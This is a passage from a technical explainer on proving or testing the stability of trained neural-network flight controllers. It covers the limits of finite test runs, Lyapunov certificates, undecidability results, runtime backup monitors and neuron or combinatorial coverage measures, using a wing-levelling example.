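If the controller has a memory, x includes the contents of the memory too.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with stability

A bounded output does not establish stability. If a designer clips the commands to 20 degrees per second, they stay bounded even when they have the wrong sign and roll the aircraft over. The tilt can also stay bounded in an unstable loop. Suppose that any disturbance, however small, grows into a steady rocking of 1.5 degrees to each side. The tilt never exceeds the 2-degree limit, but the loop is unstable because no η satisfies the definition of stability for ε = 1.

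Robustness to small input changes is a property of the network alone. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) treats it separately from closed-loop analysis. The rules u = −φ and u = +φ are equally robust, since a change of 0.1 degrees in the reading changes either command by 0.1 degrees per second, but only u = −φ levels the wings.

*Algorithmic stability* is a property of the training method. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) compares a function trained on n examples with one trained on the same examples minus one. The method is stable if their predictions for a new random input differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. A training method that ignored its data and always produced the controller u = +φ would be perfectly stable in this sense.

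Black-box tests of algorithmic stability have their own limits. Kim and Barber consider tests that assume nothing about the training method or the data, and that wrongly approve an unstable method with probability at most α. They prove that such a test approves a stable method with probability at most

α[(1 − δ*)/(1 − δ)]^κ

where δ* is the true probability of a large difference and κ is roughly the number of separate training sets that the tester's data would fill. If α and δ are both 0.1 and there is enough data for one training set, even a method whose predictions never change passes at most 11 percent of the time. With enough data for ten sets, the limit is 29 percent. Retraining on reshuffled or simulated data does not raise it. In the proof, Kim and Barber alter the training method so that it goes wrong only on a value that the test is practically certain never to try.

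### The argument from finite runs

A similar alteration works for closed loops. The argument has three premises:

- A test run has one starting state and lasts a finite time.
- Stability concerns every start near the intended state, and all later time.
- Any finite set of runs is also consistent with some unstable loop.

Only the last premise needs a proof. Suppose the log of all the runs contains a million states, and the closest to zero, apart from zero itself, is 0.001 away. A second loop could behave exactly like the tested one at every logged state, but move the state 1 percent farther from zero at each step whenever it is within 0.0005 of zero. This loop would have produced the same log. But from any start except zero, its state eventually gets more than 0.0004 away from zero. No η works for ε = 0.0004, so the second loop is unstable.

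An aircraft that can't settle closer than 0.0005 degrees is in no danger, but the same construction works at any state missing from the log, and some of the resulting loops are dangerous. One such loop could roll the aircraft over from an untested start at 20.3 degrees and still produce the same log.

The argument shows only that the log can't rule out instability, not that instability is likely. The log's limit is a special case of the one DO-178C acknowledges for testing in general. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) points out that testing depends entirely on the engineer to identify all the scenarios, and *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) applies the same limit to simulations. Both papers discuss controllers that learn in flight, but a finite log is no more complete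 when the weights are frozen.

### Growth too slow to notice

Unstable loops that pass tests need not be contrived. Suppose a controller acts 50 times a second and the tilt grows by 0.01 percent at each step:

x(new) = 1.0001x

A 20-second test has 1,000 steps. The tilt grows by a factor of 1.0001 at each step, so it grows by 10.5 percent over the test (1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.105). An aircraft that starts half a degree from level ends the test at 0.55 degrees, well within a 2-degree limit. If the flight continues, the tilt doubles after 139 seconds, passes 2 degrees after about four and a half minutes and reaches 10 degrees after ten minutes.

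More runs of the same length won't reveal the problem, because every run that starts at 1.8 degrees or less passes. A longer run would, but if the growth were ten times slower, the run would have to be about ten times as long. The tester could also look for an upward trend, but a rise of 0.05 degrees in 20 seconds is easy to miss among gusts and sensor noise.

### A small patch of bad starts

In another loop, the state x is a single number between −0.75 and 0.75. The controller shrinks x by 10 percent at each step, except when x is between 0.700 and 0.701, where it leaves x unchanged. The loop is asymptotically stable, but its region of attraction does not include that interval.

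The hole takes up 0.001 of a range 1.5 wide, so a random start falls into it with probability 1 in 1,500. No other start leads there, because a state would have to begin above 0.777 to shrink into it. The probability that 1,000 random starts all miss the hole is

(1 − 1/1,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.51

The tester therefore has a 51 percent chance of seeing 1,000 passes. The usual confidence bound would then correctly put the failure probability below 0.3 percent, but the loop would still not return to zero from every start in the range. About 4,500 runs would give a 95 percent chance of testing at least one start that fails, but the failing region could just as well be narrower.

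Whether the hole matters depends on the disturbances. The loop holds the state still there, but a gust might soon push it out, after which the controller would work normally. If the loop instead moved the state away from zero, entering the hole once could be enough to lose the aircraft.

Checking that the state gets closer to zero at each step can be misleading too. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop with two state variables, one of which shrinks to 0.14 of its value at each step while the other grows by a factor of 1.35. The closer the growth factor is to 1, the fewer the directions from which the state moves away from zero. With the factor of 1.0001 from the earlier example, the next step brings the state closer to zero from 99 percent of directions, yet every run eventually diverges unless the growing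 variable starts at exactly zero.

### What a tester can prove with an assumption

The main objection to the argument is that testers usually know something about the system. Physics or the controller's design may rule out the unstable loop that fits the log. With the right assumption, a finite set of runs can establish stability.

The simplest case is a linear loop without noise, in which each new state is a fixed matrix A times the old one. With two state variables, A contains four unknown numbers. Each recorded step gives two equations, so two steps from states in different directions determine A completely. The tester then calculates the eigenvalues of A, which give the loop's growth factors. The loop is asymptotically stable exactly when they all have size below 1. A single exact step would show that the slowly growing loop is unstable, because its growth factor would be 1.0001.

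Noise makes this harder, because the tester has to distinguish a per-step factor of 1.0001 from one of 0.9999. But over 1,000 steps these factors compound to 1.105 and 0.905, so a longer run compensates for imperfect sensors. Kundu (2020), in *Data-Driven Switching Logic Design for Switched Linear Systems*, uses finite recordings in this way to analyse several linear systems, then designs a pattern of switching between them that keeps the combined system stable.

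A trained controller is rarely linear. A ReLU network applies a linear rule plus a constant in each of many regions of the state space, and test runs in one region give no information about the rule in another.

### Stability from data when the rules switch

*Switched linear systems* are closer to this case. They have several linear rules, called modes, and apply one at each step. A switched system can be unstable even if each of its modes is stable. Suppose mode A puts twice the second variable into the first and sets the second to zero, while mode B puts twice the first variable into the second and sets the first to zero. Either mode on its own brings any state to zero in two steps. If they alternate, starting with A, a state of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0).

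Kenanian and colleagues assume that the tester does not know the modes, or which one is active, but does know how many there are. They look for the *joint spectral radius* ρ, the fastest long-run growth factor under any sequence of modes. The system is stable exactly when ρ is below 1. For runs of a single step, the method is as follows:

1. Record N steps from random directions, with a random mode in each.
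2. Find an ellipsoid around zero and the smallest factor γ such that every recorded step from its surface lands inside a copy scaled by γ.
3. Use the scenario approach to limit, with a chosen confidence, the fraction of unrecorded steps that might break this rule.
4. Calculate a correction δ, at most 1, for the part of the surface where the rule might fail. With the chosen confidence, ρ is at most γ/δ.

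The correction relies on two properties of linear rules, neither of which holds in the example with the hole. First, doubling the starting state doubles the whole run, so the ellipsoid's surface represents states at every distance. Second, the rule sends a point between two others to a point between their images, which limits how far it can send states from a small unrecorded patch.

In an example with four state variables and six modes, ρ was about 0.918. The method needed 5,820 recorded steps to give an upper bound on ρ below 1 at 95 percent confidence. Kenanian and colleagues also tried it on 10,000 random cases, and the upper bound was correct in 99.2 percent of them. Convergence slowed as the number of state variables grew.

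Berger and Wang (2022), in *Comments on "Data driven stability analysis of black-box switched linear systems"*, found a gap in the original paper's proof, which applied a theorem about convex optimisation to a non-convex problem. They showed that the conclusions still hold under an additional mild assumption.

Relying on an ellipsoid also limits the method, because some stable switched systems have no single ellipsoid that shrinks in every mode. *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) extends the method to more flexible shapes. The paper notes that deciding whether ρ is below 1 is NP-hard even when the modes are known.

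Such a guarantee would be hard to apply to a typical ReLU controller. Its rules contain constants, so doubling the state does not generally double the run. The number of regions can also be enormous, and the method requires every mode to appear with a known minimum probability.

### A limit on how fast the loop can change

A weaker assumption holds for many nonlinear controllers. If a function has a *Lipschitz constant* L, changing its input by d changes its output by at most L × d. A tester who knows L can therefore use a check at one state to bound the output at neighbouring states.

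In the example with the hole, the ordinary rule moves the state from x = 0.7 to 0.63, a distance of 0.07. Suppose the tester knows that L is at most 2 for the rule that gives the new state. The distance moved can then change by at most 3 per unit of x, 1 from the old state and 2 from the new one, so a state that stays put must be at least 0.07/3, or about 0.023, from any state near 0.7 where the tester saw normal behaviour. Checks every 0.04 would put every state within 0.02 of a check, which would rule out a hole in this part of the range.

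A real hole with sharp edges would break the assumption. If the rule changed from shrinking the state to leaving it unchanged over a distance of 0.0001, its slope there would be about 700.

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of dimensions, as it does when splitting a network's inputs into boxes. With 1,000 cells per dimension, six state variables need 10¹⁸ checks, which would take about 32 years at a billion checks per second. If the controller has memory, each number it stores adds another dimension.

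The grid must also get finer near zero, where the movement per step shrinks with the state. No finite grid reaches zero, so the tester needs a separate argument there, usually a linear approximation.

Black-box runs can't establish L, because the steepest slope observed may not be the steepest possible. For a ReLU network, an engineer can calculate an upper limit on the network's slope from the sizes of its weights, though this limit is often far too high to be useful. The rest of the information needed for L must come from the plant's equations. The objection therefore defeats the premise that any finite set of runs is consistent with some unstable loop, but only by using evidence from outside the runs.

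### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function proves stability with no need to check individual runs. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. V is like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. The ball can't climb higher than its remaining energy allows, and it eventually settles at the bottom.

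The square of the tilt will not do for the wing-leveller. If the wings are level but rolling, the tilt grows at first. A suitable function also includes the roll rate:

V = 10φ² + 4φp + 3p²

Since dφ/dt = p and dp/dt = −2φ − 2p, the rate of change of V is

dV/dt = 20φp + 4p² + 4φ(−2φ − 2p) + 6p(−2φ − 2p) = −8φ² − 8p²

This is negative everywhere except at zero. V also lies between 2.4|x|² and 10.6|x|², so V at least halves every second. The state never gets farther from zero than 2.1 times its starting distance, so η = ε/2.1 satisfies the definition of stability. The calculation covers every starting state and all later times.

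A trained network follows u = −φ only approximately. If its command is wrong by e, V still decreases as long as |e| is less than about 0.55|x|. An engineer could use network verification to prove that this limit holds for every state in a region. But if the only known limit is a constant error of 0.1 degrees per second, V is certain to decrease only where |x| is above 0.18, so the proof does not show that the wings settle exactly level.

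Lyapunov functions also give estimates of the region of attraction. Suppose the network follows the rule exactly, but only for tilts of up to 60 degrees. The set where V ≤ 31,200 lies just within that range. Because V decreases, no run that starts in the set can leave it, so the whole set belongs to the region of attraction.

Such an estimate can be much too small. At a tilt of 50 degrees, the estimated set includes only states in which the wings are rolling away from level at less than 23 degrees per second, but the aircraft could recover from 61 degrees per second without passing 60 degrees of tilt. Nguyen notes that some predictions based on Lyapunov theory are too conservative to be practical. Failing to find a Lyapunov function is not evidence of instability.

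Nguyen also complains that standard Lyapunov theory does not predict how close a system is to instability. The wing-leveller would become unstable if the delay between the reading and the command exceeded about 1.26 seconds. Engineers can calculate that figure from the linear equations, but not from V.

### Learning a certificate and then proving it

It is hard to find V by hand for a nonlinear plant with a neural controller, so researchers often train another network to represent it. A typical procedure has these steps:

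1. Choose sample states and train V to be positive and decreasing at each of them.
2. Have a verification program search the whole region for a state that breaks either condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the samples and train again.
4. If it proves that there is none, find the largest set V ≤ c that fits inside the region.

The proof in the last step is essential. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that training data are only samples from a continuous space. A learned V that decreases at a million samples is still only a candidate Lyapunov function, because it may not decrease at the points between them. The loop that moves closer to zero from 99 percent of directions illustrates this.

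States near zero are also a problem here, because V changes so little there that a program working to a numerical tolerance can't confirm that it decreases. The 2025 paper explains that some earlier methods therefore proved asymptotic stability only outside a small neighbourhood of zero, and it presents a method without this gap.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) studies a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, in a system with three state variables. It checks stability near the target separately from stability farther away. dReal, a program that checks logical statements about real numbers, confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over a specified region. Near the target, the researchers used a linear approximation, whose eigenvalues all had real parts of −7.4789 or less. In continuous time, negative real parts mean that disturbances decay, so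 the controller is stable there as well. The Lyapunov function V decreased over a larger area than the guarantee covers.

Restricting the form of V also makes the proof easier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and V together, using network structures that make V positive automatically, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. It verifies the remaining conditions with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that can represent each ReLU neuron's two cases by a variable that is either 0 or 1. It then enlarges the certified region step by step without retraining.

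The systems in these proofs are still small. The iron ball has three state variables, and the simulated quadrotor in the 2025 network verification contest has six. The 2026 work on structured networks leaves higher-dimensional systems to future research.

### No program can decide every case

Faster computers will not turn these methods into a test that always gives an answer. In 2001, Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved this for *saturated linear systems*, which have the form

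x(new) = sat(Ax)

where sat clips each value to the range from −1 to 1. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, states their theorem: given a matrix A of rational numbers, it is *undecidable* whether the system is globally asymptotically stable. No program can stop with the correct answer for every A.

Many undecidability proofs of this kind use dynamical systems that can simulate a general-purpose computer. Deciding whether such a system settles can then be equivalent to deciding whether a program ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for all programs.

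The result applies to neural controllers because a relu network can reproduce saturation exactly:

sat(v) = relu(v + 1) − relu(v − 1) − 1

Löfberg credits Korda with observing that stability is therefore undecidable for linear plants with ReLU controllers. Blondel and his co-authors also proved undecidability for continuous piecewise-linear rules, even with only three state variables. Löfberg proves a version of the result for model predictive control, in which the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, and it holds even when all states are confined to a box.

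Similarly, Korda proves that no algorithm can decide stability for all plants described by polynomials, even when they have only five state variables. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) finds that the unbounded versions of the problem remain undecidable even when a small numerical error is allowed.

These theorems assume complete knowledge of the system, so they limit white-box proof as well as testing. But they apply only to a single program that must handle every case. Löfberg stresses that engineers can still design stable controllers and verify particular ones. Finding a Lyapunov function still proves stability, and for linear systems without limits the eigenvalues always determine whether the system is stable. A general tool must return "unknown" for some inputs, run forever on some, or use conditions that are sufficient but not necessary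 for stability.

### Switching to a proven backup

If engineers can't prove that a trained controller is stable, they can pair it with a simpler backup controller whose stability they can prove. A monitor lets the trained controller act while the backup could still recover the system, and switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that an adaptive controller nearly always needs a non-adaptive supervisor above it. The same arrangement suits a controller whose parameters are fixed after training.

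For the wing-leveller, the backup could be the rule u = −φ, with a proof that covers tilts of up to 60 degrees. The monitor repeats these steps before each command:

1. Read the state and the trained controller's proposed command.
2. Calculate every state that the aircraft could reach before the next command, allowing for gusts and sensor error.
3. If V stays at or below 31,200 in all of them, send the proposed command.
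4. Otherwise, send the backup's command.

If the aircraft starts in this set and the backup can keep it there despite the permitted gusts, it never leaves, whatever the trained controller does. This is weaker than asymptotic stability, because the trained controller might rock the wings forever inside the set. The wings settle once the gusts stop if the monitor switches to the backup permanently, but they may not if it keeps switching back to the trained controller, just as switching between two stable modes can make a system unstable.

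The monitor has to act early enough to allow for momentum, which the original monitor in the F-15 simulation did not do. Acting early also prevents the trained controller from using some of its abilities. At a tilt of 50 degrees, this monitor would step in when the wings were rolling outwards at 23 degrees per second, although the backup could recover from 61 degrees per second. A better Lyapunov function would reduce this restriction, but might be harder to find and verify.

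Engineers must also build and check the backup controller, the monitor and the switch, and the flight computer must finish the calculation before every command. For some plants, such as a badly damaged aircraft, there may be no backup controller whose proof covers enough states.

Finally, the guarantee depends on the model of the plant. If the aircraft is level but rolling at 100 degrees per second, V is 30,000, so the monitor classifies the state as recoverable. The backup would stop the roll at a tilt of 32 degrees on the ordinary aircraft, but would let it reach about 90 degrees with heavy tanks on the wing tips.

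## What test coverage means for a trained controller

*Test coverage* is the share of items on a list that a set of tests has exercised. If a program has 200 lines and the tests run 150 of them, the line coverage is 75 percent. The 117 starting states in the earlier wing-leveller grid cover 100 percent of that grid but none of the states between its points. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which list it refers to, and testers of trained controllers use at least five kinds of list. The right-hand column of the table assumes that every test passed.

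| Coverage of | Items on the list | What 100 percent would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Statements, decisions or paths in the software | Every listed part of the program ran in some passing test |
| Network activity | Neurons, or patterns of neurons | Every neuron or pattern was active in some passing test |
| Inputs | Cells into which the tester divides the readings or starting states | One case in each cell passes |
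| Combinations of conditions | Sets of values, such as "icing and low speed" | Each set passes with at least one choice of the other conditions |
| Operating domain | Classes of situation in which the system should work | One case from each class passes |

Going from the listed items to all possible behaviour takes a further assumption, usually that cases belonging to the same item behave alike.

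Statisticians use "coverage" to mean something unrelated. The coverage of a confidence interval is the probability that the method produces an interval containing the true value. Vincent and colleagues measured this kind of coverage when they found that 90 to 97 percent of their bounds on robots' success rates were correct. A method can have exactly 95 percent coverage with only ten runs, which exercise almost none of the operating domain, but the interval will be very wide.

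### Code coverage

DO-178C requires more code coverage as the consequences of a failure get worse. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), for which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose a monitor disconnects a network if the load on the aircraft is high and the network is engaged, or if the pilot presses a button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

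| Load high | Network engaged | Button pressed | Disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the load and have opposite outcomes, so the load alone can change the outcome. The first and third rows show the same for the network's engagement, and the last two rows show it for the button. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second test would have disconnected the network and exposed the mistake. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ combinations when n is large.

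A trained network contains almost no logic of this kind. Many networks pass each weighted sum through tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. The code for such a network takes the same steps for every input, so a single input runs every statement. MC/DC adds nothing, because the calculation contains no decisions. A tester who runs the wing-leveller's network once, at a tilt of 30 degrees, has complete code coverage but does not know what the network will do at 31 degrees.

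Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, reach the same conclusion for networks that finish learning before use. Their working group drew on engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries. They also reject covering every parameter, because a network's behaviour depends on the combined effect of all of them.

ReLU networks do contain branches, because relu(x) treats positive and negative values differently. If the program uses one relu function for all neurons, a single input that makes some neurons positive and others negative runs both branches, so branch coverage can reach 100 percent after one test. A stricter tester could count each neuron's branches separately and try to cover every pattern of neurons that are on or off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and testing may never come close to covering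 them all.

The number of patterns that can occur may be much smaller than 2³⁰⁰. If all 300 units are in one layer and read only the roll angle and roll rate, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of those two readings. Three hundred lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions, which is few enough to test. Within a region, the network follows a fixed rule u = aφ + bp + c, so three tests that do not lie on one line determine a, b and c. Testing every region would give all the network's commands, although an engineer could also calculate them from the weights. No result about the network alone can show that the wings come level. With five readings instead of two, the limit for one layer rises to about 20 billion regions.

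### Neuron coverage and its successors

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure between these extremes. *Neuron coverage* is the fraction of neurons that at least one test activates:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in some test) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. The 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks. A test set for malware detection activated every neuron. The paper concluded that neuron coverage measures the thoroughness of a test much better than code coverage does.

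Full neuron coverage can be weak evidence that a controller works. The wing-leveller network u = relu(−φ) − relu(φ) has two neurons, and tests at −5 and 5 degrees together activate both. The same tests would also activate both neurons in a network with the opposite sign, which rolls the aircraft over, so only the test oracle can distinguish the two networks.

Two networks can even have different neuron coverage on the same tests when they always give the same command, as the first network and u = 4 relu(−φ/4) − 0.5 relu(2φ) do. If t is 2, the two tests cover both neurons of the first network, because each neuron's output reaches 5. In the second network, one neuron's output reaches 10 and the other's only 1.25, so coverage is 50 percent.

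Later measures use more detail. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, review many of them, including these:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach.
- *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the expected range.
- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in some test.
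- *Surprise coverage* measures how far the network's activity in a test is from its activity on the training data, and divides that distance into bands to be covered.

*Sign-sign coverage* adapts MC/DC. It requires two inputs between which only one neuron in a layer changes sign, and a chosen neuron in the next layer changes sign as a result. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, survey 89 papers on such measures and their uses. They include measures from a tool called FalsifAI that are made for neural controllers and take account of time. Guo and colleagues note that coverage-guided testing assumes that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes finding errors more likely.

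### Does neuron coverage predict faults?

Researchers began testing that assumption early, mostly on image classifiers. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared coverage with a score for how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. The correlation was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. In 2020, Harel-Canada and co-authors reported that raising neuron coverage could be counterproductive. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, raising coverage could produce less natural inputs and even correlate negatively with finding faults.

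*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) evaluated sign-sign coverage on one image classifier. The 200 test sets of 1,000 images contained different proportions of *adversarial* images, which are altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Test sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage, with a moderate rank correlation of −0.54, whereas they should have had higher coverage if coverage predicted faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven measures, including neuron coverage and two forms of surprise coverage, with the number of faults that subsets of test images revealed. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

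Coverage might still help a program create new tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found it less effective for this than gradient-based methods, which use the network's slopes to find small input changes that alter its answer. But retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two approaches seem to find different defects, which is a reason to use both.

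By contrast, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more "critical pathways" through a network failed more often, and the correlation was significant for every model and method tried. However, this measure counts selected pathways instead of all neurons, so the result does not show that activating more of the network in general would find more faults.

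The newest large comparison, *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), concerns language models, which differ greatly from controllers in size and purpose. It expanded a test set with inputs that caused errors and with inputs that had harmless noise. The error-causing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than the noise did, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. Coverage reflected variety better, following the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the range of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more successful adversarial inputs, by 4.56 percent according to the abstract and 3.35 percent according to the introduction.

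A coverage measure can also fail as a measurement. *Neural Coverage* (NLC), a measure from 2023, has no threshold and uses the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. For one neuron, the score is the variance. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10, the score is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC avoids such drops by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Running the smaller outputs first gives a final score of 62.5, while running them last gives 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found that the score varied by up to 10.42 percent. In all their cases, the network's last layer also contributed over 89 percent of the total, so the score hardly reflected the other layers.

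Kim and colleagues also criticise how researchers evaluate coverage. A test set made only of extreme cases may find many faults and still cover little, just as one test that crashes a program may run only a few of its lines. So a weak correlation between coverage and adversarial images does not prove that coverage is useless. Kim and colleagues suggest checking coverage measures against a wider range of faults, such as mistakes deliberately introduced into a network. In a small experiment with 101 networks altered this way, ordinary test images exposed 44 of the alterations, and slightly perturbed versions exposed 46.

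Almost all this evidence comes from classifiers, where each test is one input with one correct answer. A controller's failure may build up over hundreds of commands that each look reasonable. Although high neuron coverage is weak evidence of anything, low coverage can still be a useful warning, since it means the tests never activated part of the network.

### Covering the inputs

A tester can sometimes try every possible input to a small network without memory. If the wing-leveller receives the roll angle and roll rate as 16-bit numbers, there are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible pairs of readings. At a million evaluations a second, checking them all takes 72 minutes. This would give the largest difference between the network's command and the intended u = −φ. The earlier Lyapunov proof requires a limit on this difference, so the test could help establish stability on the model aircraft,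 except very close to wings-level, where the rounding of the readings matters.

The method does not scale, because six 16-bit readings have 2⁹⁶ combinations, which would take about 2.5 million billion years to test at the same speed. Testers therefore divide the input space into cells and try one or a few cases in each, unless they can use a set-based proof, which covers all the inputs in a cell at once. Testing every cell this way supports a claim about the untested inputs only if all the inputs in a cell pass or fail together. Delseny and colleagues point out that such cells are extremely difficult to define when the input is an image.

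### Combinations of conditions

Suppose a tester describes each flight by ten conditions, such as speed, altitude, fuel load and wind, and gives each of them four possible values. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

*Combinatorial testing* instead covers every combination of values within each small group of conditions. In *pairwise* testing, every pair of values from two different conditions must occur together in some test. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs of conditions and 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values. One test covers 45 pairs of values, so the tester needs at least 720/45 = 16 tests.

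Sixteen tests are not quite enough for ten conditions. With exactly 16, each value pair would have to occur exactly once. Any given test would then share its speed with three others, its altitude with three others, and so on. These groups of three could not overlap, because a test in two of them would repeat a value pair. Ten conditions would therefore require 30 other tests, but there are only 15. By the same count, 16 tests can cover at most five conditions, and they are enough for five.

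Twenty-eight tests are enough for ten conditions. The tester covers five conditions with 16 tests and, in each test, copies their values in the same order to the other five. This leaves out only the cases where a condition and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover those, each giving one value to all of the first five conditions and a different value to all of the other five.

Pairwise testing can miss any failure that requires three or more particular values together. The wing-leveller might cope with any two of heavy wing-tip tanks, low speed and strong gusts, but fail when all three occur at once. Ten conditions have 7,680 combinations of three values. Twenty-eight tests cover at most 3,360 of them, or 44 percent, so they are more likely to miss a failure that requires one particular combination of three than to find it. Covering all of them takes at least 64 tests, and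 covering every combination of four values takes at least 256. If a failure requires particular values of all ten conditions, only testing all 1,048,576 combinations is certain to find it.

Even then, the tests would miss some failures. A fault may appear only at a speed between two of the four chosen values, or depend on a condition that nobody listed, such as the shape of the F-15's nozzles.

Sequences make the space much larger. If all ten conditions can change every second, a ten-second run has

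(4¹⁰)¹⁰ = 4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰

possible histories. The tester could treat each condition in each second as a separate condition and cover all pairs among the resulting hundred. But disturbances often do damage by accumulating. In the earlier example of importance sampling, the wing-leveller failed exactly when each of the first three seconds brought a strong gust, which is a combination of three. A series of weaker gusts that keeps pushing as the wings rock could involve all ten seconds. If the controller has memory, earlier seconds also affect how it responds to later ones.

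### Predicting the untested cases

When tests are too slow to cover the space, engineers can predict the remaining results with a *surrogate model*, the kind of fast statistical model that Bayesian optimisation uses to choose its next run. Testers may be tempted to count untested cases as covered if the model predicts a comfortable margin.

A common choice is the *Gaussian process*, which gives each prediction an uncertainty. The tester first assumes an average margin m, a typical spread s, and a distance ℓ over which results stay similar. After one test with margin y, the predictions at a distance d from it are

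predicted margin = m + r(y − m), uncertainty = s√(1 − r²), where r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Near the test, r is nearly 1, so the prediction is close to the measured margin and the uncertainty is small. Far from the test, r is nearly 0, so both the prediction and the uncertainty are close to what the tester assumed.

The wing-leveller passed its test from 30 degrees with a margin of 0.7 degrees. Suppose the tester assumes an average margin of 1 degree, a spread of 0.5 degrees and a distance ℓ of 10 degrees. For a start at 35 degrees, the model predicts a margin of 0.74 degrees with an uncertainty of 0.24, and the true margin is 0.49. For a start at 60 degrees, it predicts a comfortable pass, with a margin of 1.00 and an uncertainty of 0.50, but the run fails. The equation of motion gives a margin of −0.6 because the wings swing 2.6 degrees past level.

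A second test at 60 degrees would correct this error, but tests become sparse when there are many conditions. If ten conditions each range from 0 to 1 and the tester runs 1,000 random tests, typically at least three quarters of new cases are more than 0.4 from the nearest test. The model's uncertainty is not a reliable indicator of these gaps, because it depends on the assumed ℓ. If the tester sets ℓ too large, the uncertainty will be low even in places where a sharp change in the network's behaviour makes the loop fail.

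Part-X builds surrogate models of this kind in separate regions of the input space. Its intervals from 0 to 0 in the falsification competition did not rule out violations. A tester can use a surrogate to choose which inputs to test next, but a prediction that the controller will pass on an input does not count as a test of that input.

### A finite test suite that is complete

Finitely many black-box tests can prove that a *finite-state machine* behaves correctly over an unlimited time. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to a definite next state. The logic that switches an autopilot on and off is often a finite-state machine.

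The *W-method*, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed in the 1970s, builds a test suite from a specification that is itself such a machine. The tester needs a way to reset the machine and a limit on how many states it has. If it has no more states than the specification, the method is:

1. Find input sequences that lead from the start to every state in the specification.
2. Find a set of input sequences, called W, whose outputs tell any two states apart.
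3. From each state, apply every sequence in W to confirm which state it is.
4. From each state, apply every single input, then every sequence in W, to confirm the output and the next state.

For example, an autopilot might have two states, off and on. Pressing its button changes the state and sets a light to show the new one. A second input, a clock tick, makes the autopilot send a levelling command if it is on and nothing if it is off. The response to a tick distinguishes the two states, so W contains only the tick. After removing tests that only repeat the start of a longer one, three remain: tick, tick; button, button, tick; and button, tick, tick. Any machine with at most two states that passes all three will match the specification for every sequence of presses and ticks, however long.

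The result depends on the limit on the number of states. A faulty autopilot that counts presses and ignores the hundredth would pass all three tests, because its counter gives it many more than two states. To allow for k extra states, the tester must also try every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs from each known state. Each extra state therefore multiplies the size of the test suite by roughly the number of different inputs.

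A trained controller on a digital computer is technically also a finite-state machine, and its designers know an upper limit on its number of states. But if its memory holds 16 numbers of 32 bits each, that limit is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The plant also has a continuous state. The method is more useful for the simple logic around a controller, such as the switch between a trained controller and its backup.

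### Learning the machine while testing it

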